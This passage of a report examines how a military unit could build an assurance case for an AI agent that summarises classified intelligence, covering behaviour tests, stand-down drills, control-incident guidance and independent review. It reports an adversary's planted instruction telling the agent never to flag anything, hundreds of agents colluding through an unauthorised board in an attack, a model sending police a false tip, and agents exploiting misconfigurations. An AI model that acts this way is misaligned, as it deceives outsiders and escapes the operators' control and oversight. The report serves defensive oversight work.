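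Specialists would still need to write or find 2,200 realistic combinations and agree on the correct label for each. The result is also weak evidence of how the agent would behave under attack. Intelligence reports quote intercepted messages and foreign websites, so an adversary may have written some of what the agent reads, including an instruction never to flag anything. The flow limits would still hold, and everyone who could open the summary would be entitled to read each of its sources. But the unit couldn't rely on its measured miss rate for those reports. A cautious official would require a person to check every summary that combines the most sensitive sources, whether or not the agent flags it.

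The proof covers the harness as written, but installers can set it up incorrectly. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that, in the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a misunderstanding with a partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Every morning, the unit could run a program that compares the installed harness with the approved copy, lists the agent's tools and permissions, and tries to reach an outside address from the agent's machine. The unit could also plant a fake report that the agent has no permission to open, and raise an alarm if anything opens it. These checks find only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, so the official still has to judge whether the list of checks is complete.

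### Which evidence an update cancels

When part of the system changes, the assurance case shows which evidence depended on that part:

| Change | Evidence the unit has to renew |
|---|---|
| A new model | Behaviour tests and stop drills |
| A new prompt | Behaviour tests |
| A rewritten harness or an additional tool | All of it, starting with the proof |
| A new analyst in the group | The configuration check on reader lists |

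If the proof holds for any model, as LLMbda's does, it remains valid when the unit switches to a new one. The 2,200 behaviour tests, however, covered only the old model. The unit has to run them again because an upgrade can behave worse than its predecessor, as AISI's results for successive OpenAI models show.

The unit also has to know when a change has happened. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can "materially modify" an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under the Pentagon's September rules on AI-assisted programming, teams have to record the models and versions they used, and contracts must let officials audit the service, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Those rules cover tools for writing software, but a unit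 with a summarising agent could keep the same record.

The June memorandum also pushes for speed, calling for rapid access to the most advanced models. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September order on counter-drone systems bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The order also asks commanders to weigh the danger of delay. It doesn't cover language models, but if a similar rule did, its effect would depend heavily on what counted as a "material" change. A new model should count even if its supplier calls the update minor, because the supplier's description is not evidence of how often the agent will miss a compilation.

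### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations deny agents access to their systems until a drill has shown that the agents stop when told to. Testers order the agent to stand down, then check that it can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. A reply of "I have stopped" isn't enough, because the harness may still be carrying out actions.

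Under the article's proposal, the drill would include agents working as a team. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping one agent would have achieved little if others had its files and could carry on.

The drill for the summarising agent should begin in the middle of a task. An operator revokes the agent's credentials, and the testers try both tools, look for processes still running and check whether any other program holds a copy of the credentials. They should repeat the drill when the network is slow and when the monitor has failed. A well-designed stop works outside the model, so the agent's compliance is helpful but not required.

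By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, 20 successful drills can't exclude a failure rate of about 14%, or one stop in seven. It takes 59 successful drills to bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 5%. A mechanism that simply cuts power to the machine needs fewer drills because engineers understand how it can fail.

The time it takes to notice a problem usually matters more than the time it takes to stop the agent. At 25 summaries an hour, the agent would produce about 13 bad summaries if an alarm came after half an hour and the stop came one minute later. In one incident TechRadar lists, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that nobody detected for 72 days. In that time, the summarising agent would write 14,400 summaries. Even a perfect drill therefore limits damage only when combined with monitoring.

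### Control incidents

Official guidance now treats an agent's departures from its task as a separate category. On 16 October 2026, two months after AISI reported that agents in its tests had acted against outsiders, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document uses the term "super intelligence" because a recent executive order told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

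The document defines a *control incident* as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on their task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A *near-miss* is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The document's examples include contacting outsiders and making payments without authorisation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes these events, where the AI system is the source, from ordinary cyber incidents, where the computer system is the target.

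An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If the summarising agent copied a report to an open folder to get round a full disk, that could be a control incident. The definition would exclude the same action if the agent were following an adversary's instruction hidden in an intercepted message. This distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but it would mislead an authorising official who counted only control incidents, because the top claim fails in both cases. The TechRadar article, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot.

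The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the main practices, which cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Operators should let an agent reach only what its task requires and send its permitted network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should test their controls and monitors by attacking them, and have a policy for shutting agents down after unintended activity or when a monitor fails. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and the shutdown mechanism work. Senior leaders must find the risk acceptable before a run starts or resumes.

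The agencies also tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The assurance case for the summarising agent therefore cannot rely on the agent having no reason to look for a gap in the folder permissions.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of agents' cyber abilities, especially when the agents have credentials, tools or network access, or when testers have switched off a model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse each tool and permission, to issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

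Both documents chiefly concern training and testing, though the American one says it may also apply to organisations that deploy agents. The Australian one excludes live environments. For live environments, CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* in May. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance advises organisations to deploy agents in steps and keep reassessing them. The technology newsletter TinyFish quotes its advice that, until evaluation methods mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". The guidance puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and a unit that handles secrets has to rely mainly on containment.

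### A case written to persuade

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and they can easily find evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People could make the same assumption about an agent with a year of clean logs.

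The usual answer is independent review by people whose job is to find defeaters and who lose nothing if the project fails. The October practices recommend outside auditors and evaluators. The reviewers need access to the harness, the raw test records and the failed runs, since a summary by the project team could leave out results that don't support its case. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that an agent's fluent account of its own conduct can't replace tool logs and network records. On a classified network, reviewers also need security clearances, which shrinks the pool and makes them more likely to know the people whose work they are judging.

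Review can't prove that an official's judgements are correct. If an official is 99% confident in each of the five parts, the confidence that all five hold could be as low as 95%, and that figure excludes any part nobody thought of. Reviewers can still keep a strong part from obscuring a weak one, as when an impressive proof depends on unreliable labels.

### A completed mission can still leak

Oktenli (2026) raises a different objection in the title of *The Pentagon’s A.I. agents could complete mission and still leak secrets*. The agent could deliver an accurate summary on time and still leak a secret, and τ-bench's test for success could miss the leak too. The unit therefore needs separate evidence about who could read each summary and what it revealed to them. The unit could also test for leaks that no single run shows by running the agent on pairs of folders that differ in one secret and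 comparing what the less privileged analysts see.

Staged access lets the unit collect such evidence while mistakes do little harm. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, began using AI agents in a handful of roles in April and has since added more. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the agents gain independence as they prove themselves and that people check all their work for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The summarising agent could start with unclassified reports, move on to secret ones while an officer approves every summary, and only later save routine summaries without approval.

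Results from each stage only partly justify moving to the next. Unclassified reports seldom combine into a top-secret fact, so thousands of good summaries of them would provide little evidence of how often the agent misses a compilation. The officer's checks in the second stage are more relevant, as long as the officer records every miss and doesn't start approving summaries without reading them.

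### Nothing for an outsider to measure

Arms-control inspectors used neutron emissions to tell the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that a model's weights and code give no comparable outward sign of whether it will escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

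This is a serious obstacle to treaties between rivals. It is a smaller one for the authorising official, who, as an insider, can demand the logs, the harness and repeated runs. For an allied government that shares its reports with the unit, the difficulty is somewhere in between. An ally can verify the flow limits and the configuration much more easily than the model's behaviour. Its inspectors can check which cables leave the room, which machines the agent can reach and whether the installed harness matches the one in the proof, but they can't measure what the model will do.

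Evidence from continued use can make up for some of what nobody could establish beforehand, but Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at NIST describe best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI after deployment as at an early stage. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that varying outputs make incidents hard to reproduce and that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The unit can make incidents easier to reproduce by keeping the records it needs to replay a run, and can make an agent easier to contain by revoking its credentials everywhere at once.

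Someone also has to check the logs for leaks. If an officer rechecks a random 10 of each day's 200 summaries, that makes 3,650 checks a year. Even if none of those summaries were bad, there could still be about 60 bad ones among the year's 73,000. The official can ask for more checks, restrict the agent to less sensitive reports, or let the authority to operate expire.
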